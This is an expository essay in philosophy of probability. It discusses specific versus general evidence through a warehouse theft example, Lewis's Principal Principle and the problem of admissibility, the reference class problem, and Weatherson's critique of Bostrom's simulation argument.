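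Testing each piece of evidence against the base rate alone would correctly classify the news about alibis as general, but it would miss some conclusive evidence. Suppose every worker has a nickname, and police find a list of the thieves' nicknames that includes "Heron". If they don't know who Heron is, the probability that Alex is guilty stays at 30%. It also stays at 30% if they learn that Alex's nickname is Heron but haven't seen the list. Neither fact would count as specific, yet together they prove his guilt. A usable criterion therefore has to allow other evidence into the background, and whether a fact counts as specific will then depend on that background.

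### Lewis's Principal Principle

Philosophers of chance have faced the same problem for more than forty years. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis asked how confident a person should be in an outcome, given her beliefs about its chance. He meant objective chance, such as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying within a year, which does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence her credence.

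Lewis began with a questionnaire about a coin to be tossed at noon. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should also be 50%. Suppose you then learn that the coin's centre of mass is off-centre and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain sure that the chance this time is 50%. Lewis says your credence should still be 50%, because such evidence bears on the outcome only through the chance. That afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. You are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%, but your credence in heads should now be close to 100%.

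Lewis's Principal Principle covers all these answers. Let C be a reasonable initial credence function, meaning a reasonable assignment of credences before any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x. Then

$$C(A\mid X,E)=x$$

for any evidence E that is compatible with X and admissible at t. Admissible evidence, in Lewis's sense, affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about its chance. The term has nothing to do with what a court will admit. Lewis's illustration happens to be a criminal case, however. Once it is settled that the suspect fired the gun, his fingerprints on the trigger add nothing to the case against him.

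Admissible evidence therefore corresponds to general evidence, and inadmissible evidence to specific evidence. Alex's debts are like the coin's earlier tosses, and his alibi is like the afternoon witness. The principle also applies when people are unsure of the chance, in which case they should average over the possibilities. In Lewis's example, someone gives credence 27% to a chance of 50%, 22% to a chance of 35% and 51% to a chance of 80%, and so should have credence 62% in heads. The 45% for Alex, before anyone knew how many names the foreman had drawn, was the same kind of average.

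Investigators can use the earlier chance of 30% even though they arrive after the draw, when on Lewis's view Alex's chance of being a thief is already either zero or one. Meacham gives the example of a coin tossed in 1900. If you know that its chance of heads was 50% and have no inadmissible evidence, your credence in heads should be 50%, even though you were not yet born when it was tossed. This works because the principle constrains initial credences, whatever the date of the chance.

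How much the principle requires depends on how much evidence is admissible. It would never apply to anyone who knew anything besides the chance if no evidence were admissible, and it would contradict itself if all evidence were, since someone who had seen the coin land heads would need a credence of both 50% and 100%. Lewis wrote that he had "no definition of admissibility to offer", but he named two kinds of evidence that are generally admissible: facts about history up to the time of the chance, and facts about how chances depend on history. Even the first kind had exceptions, such as a past prophecy by a genuine seer. Twenty-five years later, Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, still found no agreement about what should count as admissible.

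### Attempts at a definition

*Understanding Admissibility* (Masterton, 2013) reviews the attempts to do better. In 1994, Lewis accepted Thau's argument that evidence is admissible only relative to a particular outcome. Loewer later proposed that evidence is admissible for an outcome if it provides information about the outcome only through information about the outcome's chance. Masterton uses screening off to state this formally. E is admissible for A if C(A | X, E) = C(A | X) for every proposition X about the chance of A. This is the criterion from the warehouse example, with chances in place of base rates.

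The formula does not specify whose credences C represents. If it represents one person's, admissibility varies from person to person. Masterton imagines someone convinced that any coin he tosses on a Tuesday will land heads. For him, "it is Tuesday" is inadmissible evidence about the next toss. If the formula must hold for every reasonable initial credence function, admissibility is the same for everyone, but we can hardly find out what is admissible except by stipulating what reasonable people would think. Masterton considers the personal version unacceptably subjective and the impersonal version mostly uninformative.

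Lewis also came to think that admissibility has degrees, which might help with Bob. One measure is one minus the size of the change in probability. Proof that Bob is innocent changes Alex's probability of guilt by 0.003, so it is almost perfectly admissible, with a score of 0.997. But the measure has a serious fault, because conclusive proof that Alex himself is innocent would also score high if his probability of guilt was already low. It would score 0.70 with a draw of 30 names and 0.99 with a draw of one. Masterton notices the same fault with an infallible soothsayer, whose prophecy of heads would be admissible to degree 1/2 and whose prophecy of a six on a die would be admissible to degree 1/6.

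Masterton's remedy is to take the lowest score across all possible chances. If the foreman could have drawn any number of names from 1 to 99, proof of Bob's innocence scores 0.99, Alex's alibi about 0.48, and proof of Alex's innocence 0.01. This ranking is sensible, but it provides no cutoff between specific and general evidence, and small effects still add up. Proof that 70 of Alex's colleagues are innocent scores 0.30, lower than his own alibi, although each of the 70 proofs scores about 0.97 or more when it arrives.

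Meacham argues that Lewis's paper implies an exact definition of admissible evidence after all. The definition divides all the ways the world could be into cells, each of which fixes the whole of history up to some moment and a complete theory of how chances work. Each cell therefore fixes Alex's chance. Evidence is admissible relative to a claim about that chance if, among the cells where the claim holds, it rules each one in or out as a whole. Alex's alibi is inadmissible because the same history up to the draw could lead to a friend who vouches for him or to no such friend, so the alibi rules out only part of some cells. Meacham suggests that Lewis held back from this definition partly because of worlds where time loops back on itself, in which "history up to now" has no clear meaning.

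The definition is exact, but it does not separate specific from general evidence. Rain on the day after the theft also splits cells, so it is inadmissible, although nobody would call it specific evidence about Alex. The watcher's statement, made after the draw, is inadmissible for the same reason. Meacham points out that inadmissible information need not move anyone's credence away from the chance if it is independent of the outcome. But then we are distinguishing the rain from the alibi by its independence of the outcome given the chance, which is the screening-off criterion again.

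### Maria's dinner

The screening-off criterion also faces problems when applied to chances. In *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles*, Wallmann and Hawthorne (2018) prove that many innocent-looking statements must be inadmissible for anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability. Their results hold on any account in which admissible evidence leaves credence equal to the chance.

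In their main example, Maria and John are watching a game of craps. The next toss of two fair dice has a 1/6 chance of totaling seven, and Maria's credence that it will is also 1/6. John, whom she trusts, tells her that he will buy her dinner this evening if and only if the next toss comes up seven. This seems to give Maria information about her dinner but not about the dice.

Suppose that before John spoke, Maria thought a dinner 10% likely and unconnected with the dice. She had four possibilities to consider, with these probabilities:

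| | John buys dinner | John does not buy dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1/60 | 9/60 |
| Not seven | 5/60 | 45/60 |

John's statement rules out a seven without a dinner and a dinner without a seven. The two remaining possibilities have probabilities in the ratio 1 to 45, so Maria's credence in a seven falls from 1/6 to 1/46, or about 2%. If she had thought a dinner 90% likely, the same steps would have raised her credence to 64%. In general, if r is the chance of a seven, s is the probability of a dinner given a seven, and t is the probability of no dinner given no seven, her new credence is

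$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-r}{r}\times\frac{t}{s}}$$

This equals r only if s and t are equal. If the dinner and the dice are independent, that means Maria must have thought a dinner exactly 50% likely. She could not have thought this about every promise John might have made, since he could have named any of several restaurants.

A one-way promise has a similar effect. If John says only that he will buy dinner if the toss is a seven, and Maria had thought he was 50% likely to buy dinner, her credence in a seven falls to 1/11. If she had thought he was stingy and only 1% likely to buy dinner, it falls to 1/501. She should then refuse a bet on seven even at odds that would be extremely generous for fair dice.

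Wallmann and Hawthorne also prove that if a statement moves credence away from the chance, its negation must do so too, provided both are possible. The original credence is an average of the credences given the statement and given its negation, so if one is higher than the original, the other must be lower. This is why lacking an alibi had to count against Alex if having one counted in his favour.

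### What John's promise means

Wallmann and Hawthorne answer their own example by pointing out that the calculation treats John's statement as a bare claim that the dinner and the seven will either both happen or both fail to happen. An actual promise makes the dinner depend on the dice. John will wait for the roll and then act accordingly, and he can keep his word whatever the result. If a seven would be no evidence for or against his having such a plan, learning of the plan leaves Maria's credence in a seven at 1/6 and changes her credence in a dinner from 10% to 1/6. Lewis had anticipated part of this. He warned that some bare conditionals are inadmissible because they amount to little more than a denial of their "if" clause, and he required a stronger kind of conditional for statements about how chance depends on history.

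This seems the right way to understand a promise about a future toss, but it is less helpful once the outcome is settled, as in a criminal investigation. Suppose a source knows whether Alex took part and whether a certain van was at the depot that night, and reveals only that the two answers match. If investigators had thought the van was 10% likely to have been there, regardless of whether Alex took part, the probability that he took part falls from 30% to about 4.5%. No later action can make the answers match, and the fall looks reasonable because the van was probably absent, which, given the match, means Alex probably did not take part.

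Wallmann and Hawthorne disagree about how far this defence extends. Hawthorne thinks such statements should move credence away from the chance, but Wallmann thinks many of them should not, and concludes that Bayesian accounts of direct inference fail. They disagree most when the 10% is not based on evidence. Probability theory treats a hunch about the van the same way as a figure from a logbook, so a hunch can override a known chance.

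Another possible reply is that the trouble comes from careless formalism. Ordinary probability theory gives no special status to a proposition such as "the chance of a seven is 1/6". *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) tests this reply in a framework that Gaifman developed in the 1980s, where each such proposition corresponds to a definite event. The problem remains, because if Maria thinks a dinner has probability d, her credence in a seven becomes d/(5 − 4d), which is 1/6 only when d is 0.5. The paper also shows that for most pairs of propositions in a finite space of equally probable worlds, most further propositions change the probability of one given the other.

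Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, illustrate the point with dice. On a fair six-sided die, the chance of rolling a four or a five is 1/3, and it remains 1/3 if you learn that the roll was odd. On a fair five-sided die, the chance is 2/5, and learning anything new about the roll changes it. Five is prime, so fours and fives cannot make up 2/5 of any smaller set of faces. The same holds for larger spaces. Among 4,482 equally probable worlds, some nontrivial propositions are admissible, but among 4,481 or 4,483 none are.

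These counts are less alarming than they sound because they include every possible set of worlds, and most of those sets correspond to nothing anyone would ever say. If the foreman's draw was unrelated to eye colour, learning that Alex has blue eyes leaves his probability at exactly 30%. But the counts do show that admissibility depends on both the outcome and the claim about its chance, as Wroński and colleagues argue.

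Wroński and colleagues would prefer to remove admissibility from the principle and require only that C(A | X) = x. Meacham had already shown that this simple version is too weak. Suppose the foreman drew the names either from a box or from a hat, with equal probability, and that Alex's chance was 30% either way. An investigator is certain that Alex is innocent if the foreman used a box, and thinks him 60% likely to be guilty if he used a hat. These credences average 30%, so the simple version permits them, but they are plainly unreasonable. They also consider a version that conditions on the chances of everything at once, which would distinguish the box from the hat if the two methods differed in any chance. The simple version needs something like the admissibility clause, which requires that further facts about the method make no difference once the chance is known.

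### Screening off in the other direction

One of Wallmann and Hawthorne's results helps explain why the alibi is different. Suppose a medical theory gives 50-year-old men with a certain profile an 83% chance of developing Alzheimer's disease by age 70. Chuck fits the profile, and a brain scan shows a moderate build-up of plaque. Wallmann and Hawthorne assume that, given whether Chuck will develop the disease, the probability of this scan result does not depend on the chance the theory assigned him. They prove that under this assumption the scan is inadmissible if it is at all relevant to whether he will develop the disease.

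Alex's alibi has the same structure. A thief would produce it with probability 0.05 whether the foreman drew 30 names or 60. Guilt or innocence therefore screens off the rate from the alibi. With general evidence, the screening runs the other way, and the rate screens off the evidence from guilt. This suggests a stricter test for specific evidence. E must be relevant to H, and

$$P(E\mid H,K)=P(E\mid H)$$

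must hold for every rate K that might be the true one, with the same condition when H is false.

Evidence can now be neither general nor specific, which helps with two of the three awkward cases. If Alex took part, the probability that Bob is innocent is 70/99 if 30 names were drawn and 40/99 if 60 were. Alex's guilt therefore does not screen off the rate from Bob's innocence, so Bob's alibi is no longer specific to Alex. "Alex works nights" is not specific either. If the foreman drew 40% of the night workers and 20% of the day workers, two thirds of the thieves work nights, but if he drew 30% of each, only half do. An alibi from a fellow worker also fails to be specific, because its reliability depends on the number of thieves.

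The news about unreliable alibis is harder to deal with. Once investigators know that Alex has an alibi, the news is relevant to his guilt. If he is guilty, the number of names the foreman drew has no bearing on whether such alibis are often false. The stricter test therefore counts the news as specific evidence about Alex, even though it concerns alibis in general.

Both tests also require a choice of rate, and Wallmann and Hawthorne show that a Bayesian cannot leave that choice open. The warehouse with two boxes has an overall rate of 30%, with 40% for the night shift and 20% for the other shift. If q is an investigator's credence that Alex works nights, the laws of probability give Alex a probability of 0.40q + 0.20(1 − q). This equals 30% only if q is 0.5. An investigator with a hunch that Alex is 80% likely to work nights must therefore assign him a probability of 36%, which departs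 from the overall rate without any evidence.

One response is to forbid the hunch and hold q at 0.5 until there is evidence. This is natural in the warehouse, because half the workers are on nights. Elsewhere it would mean deriving the probability that a person belongs to a group from the rates alone. The other response is to stop using the overall rate whenever someone knows a narrower one, even if nobody knows whether it applies. Hawthorne finds this surprising but reasonable. Wallmann finds it too implausible to accept, because investigators who knew the 40% rate for night workers could then no longer rely on the 30% for Alex, even before they had any reason to think he worked nights.

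## Is specific evidence just a narrower reference class?

We can write Alex's alibi as a base rate. If the foreman drew 30 names, 4.1% of workers with an alibi like Alex's are thieves (1.5 of every 36.5). An investigator could therefore skip Bayes' theorem and use that rate as Alex's probability of being a thief, just as an insurer uses the rate for a customer's group.

The same method works for any other evidence about a worker. Dana belongs to the group of workers whom a guard reports seeing at the loading bay, and we should expect 77% of that group to be thieves. On this view, specific evidence is just general evidence about a smaller reference class (the group whose base rate we use to set the probability for one of its members).

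The rewriting hides the fact that the 4.1% depends on both the foreman's draw and the quality of the alibi. If he drew 60 names, the rate would rise to 13%, even though the alibi is as good as before. An investigator who had written down only the 4.1% could not work out the new figure. This is a reason to record the two numbers separately, but it does not show that an alibi is a different kind of thing from a statistic.

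General evidence can narrow a reference class, as an alibi does. Imagine many warehouses with 100 workers each. At half of them, 30 workers stole goods, and at the other half, 60 did. Before the watcher's report, Alex belongs to the class of all these workers, 45% of whom are thieves. The report moves him into the class of workers at warehouses with 30 thieves, where the rate is 30%. The remaining difference is that the report moves all 100 workers at Alex's warehouse together, while the alibi moves Alex and leaves most of his colleagues in the class they were in. This is the working distinction restated in terms of classes, and it depends on which classes we are allowed to use.

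### The narrowest class

The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that every individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. To estimate the probability that Smith will live to 61, someone could look up the survival rate for Englishmen of fifty or the rate for people with consumption, and would expect very different answers.

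Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, called this the problem of the reference class and proposed a rule that most later writers have adopted. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes the rule as finding the narrowest class for which we have suitable statistics and using the frequency in that class as our degree of belief. Suppose a doctor knows that her patient Eric has jaundice and that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. She should be 80% confident that Eric has hepatitis. If she also knew the rate for jaundiced patients of Eric's age, she should use that instead.

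Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including those that define it as frequency and those that define it as degree of belief. He thinks the versions that escape do so by leaving it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

The rule does catch a common mistake. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin about his club in Washington, where most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. A white woman handed Franklin, a black member, her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. He replied that a uniformed attendant could help her, and that all the attendants were in uniform. She had relied on the share of black people at the club who were attendants,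 when she could see that Franklin belonged to a narrower group, people without uniforms, that contained no attendants.

When two classes overlap and neither contains the other, the rule gives no answer. Bacchus and colleagues describe Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease affects 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers, but nobody has figures for people with both. Reichenbach would draw no conclusion about Fred, and Henry Kyburg's theory of direct inference puts his probability somewhere between 0 and 1. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn (2012) finds it reasonable in such cases to place the probability between the two rates, provided that we have no other relevant figures. He later argued at length against Reichenbach's refusal to draw any conclusion in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*.

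Usually, though, we also know the rate in the whole population. Suppose it is 5%. High cholesterol then multiplies the odds of heart disease by about 3.4, and heavy smoking multiplies them by about 1.9. If the two are unrelated both among people who get the disease and among people who do not, Fred's risk is about 25%, well above the rate for either group alone. We get this answer by treating cholesterol and smoking as two pieces of evidence about Fred. Choosing one group's rate, or a figure between the two, would give an estimate that is too low.

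Roth and Tolbert take another case of competing classes from Bolinger. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of the spectators were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we classify him as a spectator, a Scout or a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert present this as a case where the evidence supports several incompatible answers.

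In fact, Alfred must have paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who was both.

We cannot read that conclusion off the rate for any one of the three classes. The example therefore supports Bacchus and colleagues, who think that searching for a single correct class is a mistake because it discards the rest of what we know. Their method considers every possible state of the world that fits all the available information, treats these states as equally probable, and calculates the fraction in which the hypothesis is true. This method handles Alfred's case. Its weakness is that the answer can depend on the vocabulary used to describe the possible states, as Thorn points out.

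### Classes with one member

We can keep narrowing Alex's class until it contains nobody but Alex. The frequency of thieves in that class is either 0 or 1, and anyone who knew which would not need probabilities. If we must always prefer the narrowest class, it seems we can never use a statistic about a larger one.

Reichenbach's demand for "suitable statistics" is supposed to prevent this, and Kyburg made it more exact by expressing every frequency as an interval. Under his rule, a narrower class overrides a broader one only if its interval does not contain the broader one's. The class containing only Alex therefore can't override a broader class, because all we know about its frequency is that it lies somewhere from 0 to 1. Bacchus and colleagues illustrate the rule with a magpie called Tweety. Suppose we know that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies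 do. The figure for magpies gives us no reason to think they differ from other birds, so we should use the figure for birds.

Thorn adapts an example to show that Kyburg's rule is too lenient. Of all the balls in urns made by a certain company, 51% are red. A ball in one of the company's urns, which holds exactly 100 balls, therefore has a 51% probability of being red. We then inspect the urn under a light that shows only which balls are white, and we count 49 white ones. At most 51 of the balls can be red, and there may be far fewer, so we should no longer be 51% confident that our ball is red. But the interval for this urn, from 0% to 51%, still contains 51%, so the rule leaves our confidence at 51%.

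Thorn thinks that direct inference should instead use expected frequencies. An expected frequency is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by how probable each one is. *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* (Thorn 2017) gives the example of Bill, who serves in a company of 100 soldiers, 25 of them non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to its ten-person command unit, and we know that either two or three members of the unit are non-commissioned officers. Thorn counts the possible groups of ten soldiers from the company that contain two or three such officers. Slightly more of these groups have two than three, so the expected frequency for the unit, and therefore the probability that Bill is a non-commissioned officer, is just under 25%. If we knew nothing about the unit, the probability would be exactly 25%, because the average rate over all possible groups of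 ten equals the rate for the company.

This resolves the case of the one-member class. Its expected frequency of thieves is the probability that Alex is a thief, which is 30% before we hear his alibi and 4.1% afterwards. The 4.1% was already an expected frequency, since a warehouse can't contain 1.5 thieves with alibis, and Alex may be the only worker there with an alibi.

But the rule to use the narrowest class no longer helps us find the probability. The narrowest class always has one member, and its expected frequency is the probability we wanted to find. We still have to decide which evidence should go into the estimate, which was the original question.

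### Classes made with "or"

Contrived classes cause a worse problem. Bacchus and colleagues return to Eric, the patient with jaundice, and consider the class of people who either have jaundice without hepatitis or are Eric. Eric belongs to this class by definition, and it is narrower than the class of all patients with jaundice, so it takes precedence under Reichenbach's rule.

Suppose Eric is one of 1,000 patients with jaundice, and 800 of them have hepatitis. We can form a narrower class from Eric and the patients who don't have hepatitis. If Eric has hepatitis, this class has 201 members, and he is the only one with the disease. If he doesn't, it has 200 members, and none of them has it. Either way, we know the rate of hepatitis in this class almost exactly, and it is close to zero. We can also group Eric with the patients who do have hepatitis, and then the rate is close to 100%.

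| Class that contains Eric | Rate if he has hepatitis | Rate if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with jaundice | 80% | 80% |
| Those without hepatitis, plus Eric | 0.5% | 0% |
| Those with hepatitis, plus Eric | 100% | 99.9% |

Both artificial classes are narrower than the natural one and have excellent statistics. But their rates are worthless as a guide to Eric, because we worked them out without learning anything about him.

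Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock both restricted the permissible reference classes in ways that rule out classes formed with "or". Kyburg observed that his restriction did not completely remove the problem. Bacchus and colleagues object that ruling out these classes also excludes useful statistics. In their example, the inherited disease Tay-Sachs occurs only in two distinct populations, and the only available figure is that 2% of babies in the two populations combined have it. A doctor with a patient from one of these populations should surely use the 2% figure, but the restriction excludes it because its reference class is "babies from the first population or the second".

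Kyburg and Pollock said that their restrictions required properties to be projectable, a term from Nelson Goodman's work on induction. Roughly, a property is projectable if we can reasonably generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones. Thorn complains that neither explained how to recognise such properties, so they could use the term to dismiss any awkward example. In one such example, Herman is a sea tortoise, at least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. It follows that at least 9/11 (about 82%) of the creatures that are birds or sea tortoises can fly, but nobody should conclude that Herman is 82% likely to fly.

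Thorn proposes a test to replace the undefined term. Direct inference assumes that the individual is as likely to have the feature as a randomly chosen member of the class, so Thorn asks how we could have learned the class's rate. On this test, the rate is not relevant to the individual if we could have learned it only by treating him, or a smaller group we know contains him, differently from the rest of the class.

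The test handles these examples well. We know hepatitis is rare in Eric's first artificial class only because we know everybody else in it is free of the disease, and we don't know that about Eric. We know only from facts about birds that most members of the class of birds and sea tortoises fly, and Herman isn't a bird. The 2% figure for Tay-Sachs passes, provided it came from a survey of the combined population and we have no separate information about the two halves. So the test excludes a class if the calculation of its rate has already set the individual apart, whether or not the class contains an "or".

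### Why prefer a narrower class at all?

Most writers since Venn have thought the preference for narrower classes too obvious to need an argument. Thorn's 2017 paper gives an argument based on accuracy, which the warehouse example can illustrate. We assign each worker a probability of being a thief and square its difference from the truth, which is 1 for a thief and 0 for an innocent worker. The lower the sum of these squares for all 100 workers, the more accurate the probabilities. As before, 20 of the 50 night workers and 10 of the 50 day workers are thieves.

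| Probabilities | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 21.0 |
| 40% for night workers, 20% for day workers | 20.0 |
| 4.1% for workers with an alibi like Alex's, 44.9% for the rest | 17.1, on average |

Thorn proves a general result of this kind. Suppose a person must give the same probability to individuals she cannot tell apart. Then no assignment of probabilities has a better total score than the one that matches the frequency in each of the narrowest classes she can distinguish.

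The theorem holds for every proper scoring rule, such as squared error, on which people expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Plain distance from the truth is not a proper scoring rule. For the 50 night workers, a probability of 40% gives a total distance of 24, while 0% gives only 20, so the rule would reward somebody for saying that none of them was a thief. Thorn accepts that plain distance has some appeal as a measure of accuracy, and that his theorem will not persuade anyone who prefers it.

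He also acknowledges that the theorem applies only when we know the frequency for every relevant class, although he extends it to expected frequencies, and that it concerns totals for a whole population. It therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer about any one person. If Alex works nights and is innocent, using the rate for his shift raises his probability of guilt from 30% to 40%, which is further from the truth.

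The theorem applies equally to an alibi and a shift, because both sort the workers into groups with different rates of theft. The alibi reduces the error more because its groups differ more, with rates of 4.1% and 44.9%, compared with 40% and 20% for the shifts. If accuracy over a population were all that mattered, specific evidence would be better than a coarse statistic only in degree.

Roth and Tolbert reach a related result for statistical models that make predictions about many people at once. Suppose two models match the known rates for every group checked so far, yet often give different probabilities for the same person. We can collect all the people to whom the first model gives a much higher probability than the second. If this group is large enough, we can measure its actual rate, and at least one model must be wrong about it. We can correct that model and repeat the process until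 the two models give similar probabilities for most of the population. But the method needs a group large enough to measure, and Roth and Tolbert accept that it does not solve the problem for a single individual. A court trying Alex must judge one person, much as the judges in the later Shonubi case had to choose a comparison group for one smuggler.

### Humans, Sims and sumans

The debate over whether we live in a computer simulation is a harder test of the idea that specific evidence is whatever narrows a person's class. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we should take this possibility seriously unless advanced civilisations are extremely rare or almost never simulate their ancestors. As part of the argument, he claims that if we have no specific information about whether we are simulated, our confidence that we are should equal the fraction of people with experiences like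 ours who are simulated.

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, attacked that step. He calls a conscious simulated person a Sim and writes the principle as

$$Cr(\text{Sim}\mid f_{\text{Sim}}=x)=x$$

where Cr is a rational person's credence and f is the fraction of human-like people who are Sims. The principle is plausible, he says, because it seems to be one case of a general rule that holds for other properties as well. The general rule cannot hold for every property, since someone may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she does. Bostrom restricts it to cases where we have no information about which of the people we are. Weatherson first takes this to mean that the rule applies to any property that a person does not know whether she has.

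Even with this restriction, the rule leads to a contradiction. Consider a perfectly rational woman called Rat, who knows that more than 90% of human-like people are Sims. Last night she was listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking vodka, rocking in her chair and thinking about Bostrom's argument when she stubbed her toe. Let C be the property of having had an experience almost exactly like that. Rat knows that she has C, and that hardly anybody else does. Weatherson now defines two new properties:

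| | Has C | Does not have C |
|---|---|---|
| Human | suman | him |
| Sim | him | suman |

A suman is a human with C or a Sim without it. A him is a Sim with C or a human without it. Since hardly anyone has C, nearly all Sims are sumans and nearly all humans are hims. So the fraction of people who are sumans is almost the same as the fraction who are Sims, and certainly above 85%.

Rat cannot tell whether she is human or a Sim, and this leaves her equally unsure whether she is a suman. The rule applies to both properties, and it requires her to be more than 90% confident that she is a Sim and more than 85% confident that she is a suman. At least 75% of her confidence must then go to being both. But a Sim who is also a suman does not have C. Her confidence that she has C therefore satisfies

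$$Cr(C)\le 2-Cr(\text{Sim})-Cr(\text{suman})<2-0.90-0.85=0.25$$

Rat knows that she stubbed her toe last night, and nobody can know something while giving it a probability below one in four, so the rule must be false.

Rat knows that she has C, so she is a suman only if she is human. The rule therefore leads to a contradiction, because it makes her over 90% confident that she is a Sim and over 85% confident that she is human.

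The obvious reply is that Rat does have information about whether she is a suman, because she knows that if she is one, she is one of the rare human ones. Weatherson considers a restriction along these lines, on which the rule does not apply to a property when Rat knows that if she has it, she belongs to some narrower group of those who do. This excludes "suman", but it also excludes "Sim", because Rat knows that if she is a Sim, she is one of the rare Sims who are hims.

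He thinks every purely formal restriction will fail in this way, because the definitions work equally well in both directions. We defined sumans and hims in terms of humans and Sims, but we could instead define a human as a suman with C or a him without it, and a Sim as a him with C or a suman without it. To somebody who grew up with the words "suman" and "him", "human" would look like the artificial term with an "or" in it, so what a ban on such classes excludes depends on which words we start with.

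Goodman had used the same device against simple accounts of induction. A thing is "grue" if it is green and we examine it before some future date, or if it is blue and we do not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, and the logical form of the two predicates does not explain why.

The same trick works in the warehouse. Suppose Alex is the only worker with a scar on his left hand. Call a worker "turned" if he is a thief with such a scar or an innocent man without one. If 30 of the 100 workers are thieves, then 71 workers are turned if Alex is a thief, and 69 if he is not. A rule that matched confidence to proportions would therefore make Alex about 70% likely to be turned. Since he has the scar, he is turned only if he is a thief, so the rule would also make him about 70% likely to be a thief.

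The foreman drew names from a box, and the scar had no effect on the draw. Alex is turned only if the foreman drew his name, which had a 30% chance. Each of his colleagues is turned only if the foreman did not draw his, which had a 70% chance. The average for all 100 is about 70%, but that average is wrong for Alex. We know this from how the foreman chose his crew, however we describe the workers.

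### Bostrom's reply and the appeal to natural properties

Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, answered Weatherson on several points, including the properties modelled on "grue". He also corrected some misreadings, including Weatherson's description of him as arguing that we are probably simulated. The argument allows that such simulations may be rare, and Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at around 20%.

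Bostrom's original paper contains the material for a good defence on the main point. In its example, a certain percentage of people carry a particular sequence in an inactive part of their DNA, and nobody has found any link between the sequence and any observable trait. If 90% of people carry it, someone who has not taken a genetic test should be 90% confident that she does. This looks undeniable, yet we could define a "suman" version of the sequence, using Rat's stubbed toe, and derive the same contradiction. If Weatherson's trick showed that we may never infer an individual's probability from a proportion, it would rule out this inference and most of those made in medicine and insurance.

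The comparison shows that the trick alone does not refute Bostrom, but Weatherson's case does not depend on it. He thinks the most promising version of the rule concerns a person's credences before she has any evidence, and he does not object to that version. To derive Rat's present credence from it, Bostrom needs the further premise that all of Rat's evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is a Sim.

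Weatherson gives three reasons to doubt it. The first is that a person's evidence may include more than her experiences. If Rat's evidence is that she sees a table, and a Sim only seems to see one, their evidence differs even if everything feels the same to them. The second is that facts can each be independent of a hypothesis when taken separately but not when taken together, like the list of nicknames and Alex's own nickname in the warehouse example. The third is that Bostrom seems to treat having no reason to think the evidence favours either side as a reason to think it favours neither. The same reasoning would let us conclude that Rat's evidence is independent of whether she is a suman, which brings back the contradiction.

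The first of these reasons is the most ambitious and the least persuasive. In a blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004), Weatherson defends it by comparing a person who has drunk two martinis with one who has drunk four. The second person can't tell that he is in worse condition than the first, but the first may still be able to tell that he is safe on the stairs. Likewise, even if a Sim can't tell that he is a Sim, a human may be able to tell that she is human. This is a fair point about knowledge, but it helps Rat only if she is in fact human, and she can't check that first if she is wondering whether she is human or a Sim. Birch raises a related objection, accusing Bostrom of selective scepticism.

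In the same post, Weatherson suggests that the relevant class might be as narrow as the beings whose experiences he could not tell apart from his own. He is probably its only member, so if he is material, as he believes, 100% of the class is material. As with the earlier one-member class, we can know this frequency only if we already know whether he is material.

A defender of Bostrom might instead appeal to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Being human is a natural property and being a suman is not, so perhaps we should apply the rule only to natural properties. We seem to need some such preference anyway to solve Goodman's puzzle, since it would also explain why we expect emeralds to be green rather than grue.

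Weatherson replies that this gets the lesson of Goodman's puzzle backwards. Evidence should mainly change our confidence in natural hypotheses. Each green emerald we find should make us more confident that all emeralds are green, but should do little to raise our confidence that they are all grue. On Bostrom's premise, everything Rat has ever experienced leaves the probability of the natural hypothesis, that she is human, unchanged, while the probability of the artificial one, that she is a suman, falls from above 85% to below 15%.

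This reply goes too far. The hypothesis that Rat carries the DNA sequence is natural enough, and its probability should not change when she stubs her toe either. Most evidence does not bear on most hypotheses, even natural ones. But Weatherson is right that we cannot tell from a hypothesis's naturalness which evidence bears on it. The DNA example stipulates that the sequence has no known links to any trait, and we understand in general how people inherit such sequences. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how simulators would choose the lives of the people they create. They might prefer unusual lives to dull ones, in which case Rat's experiences would be evidence about whether she is a Sim.

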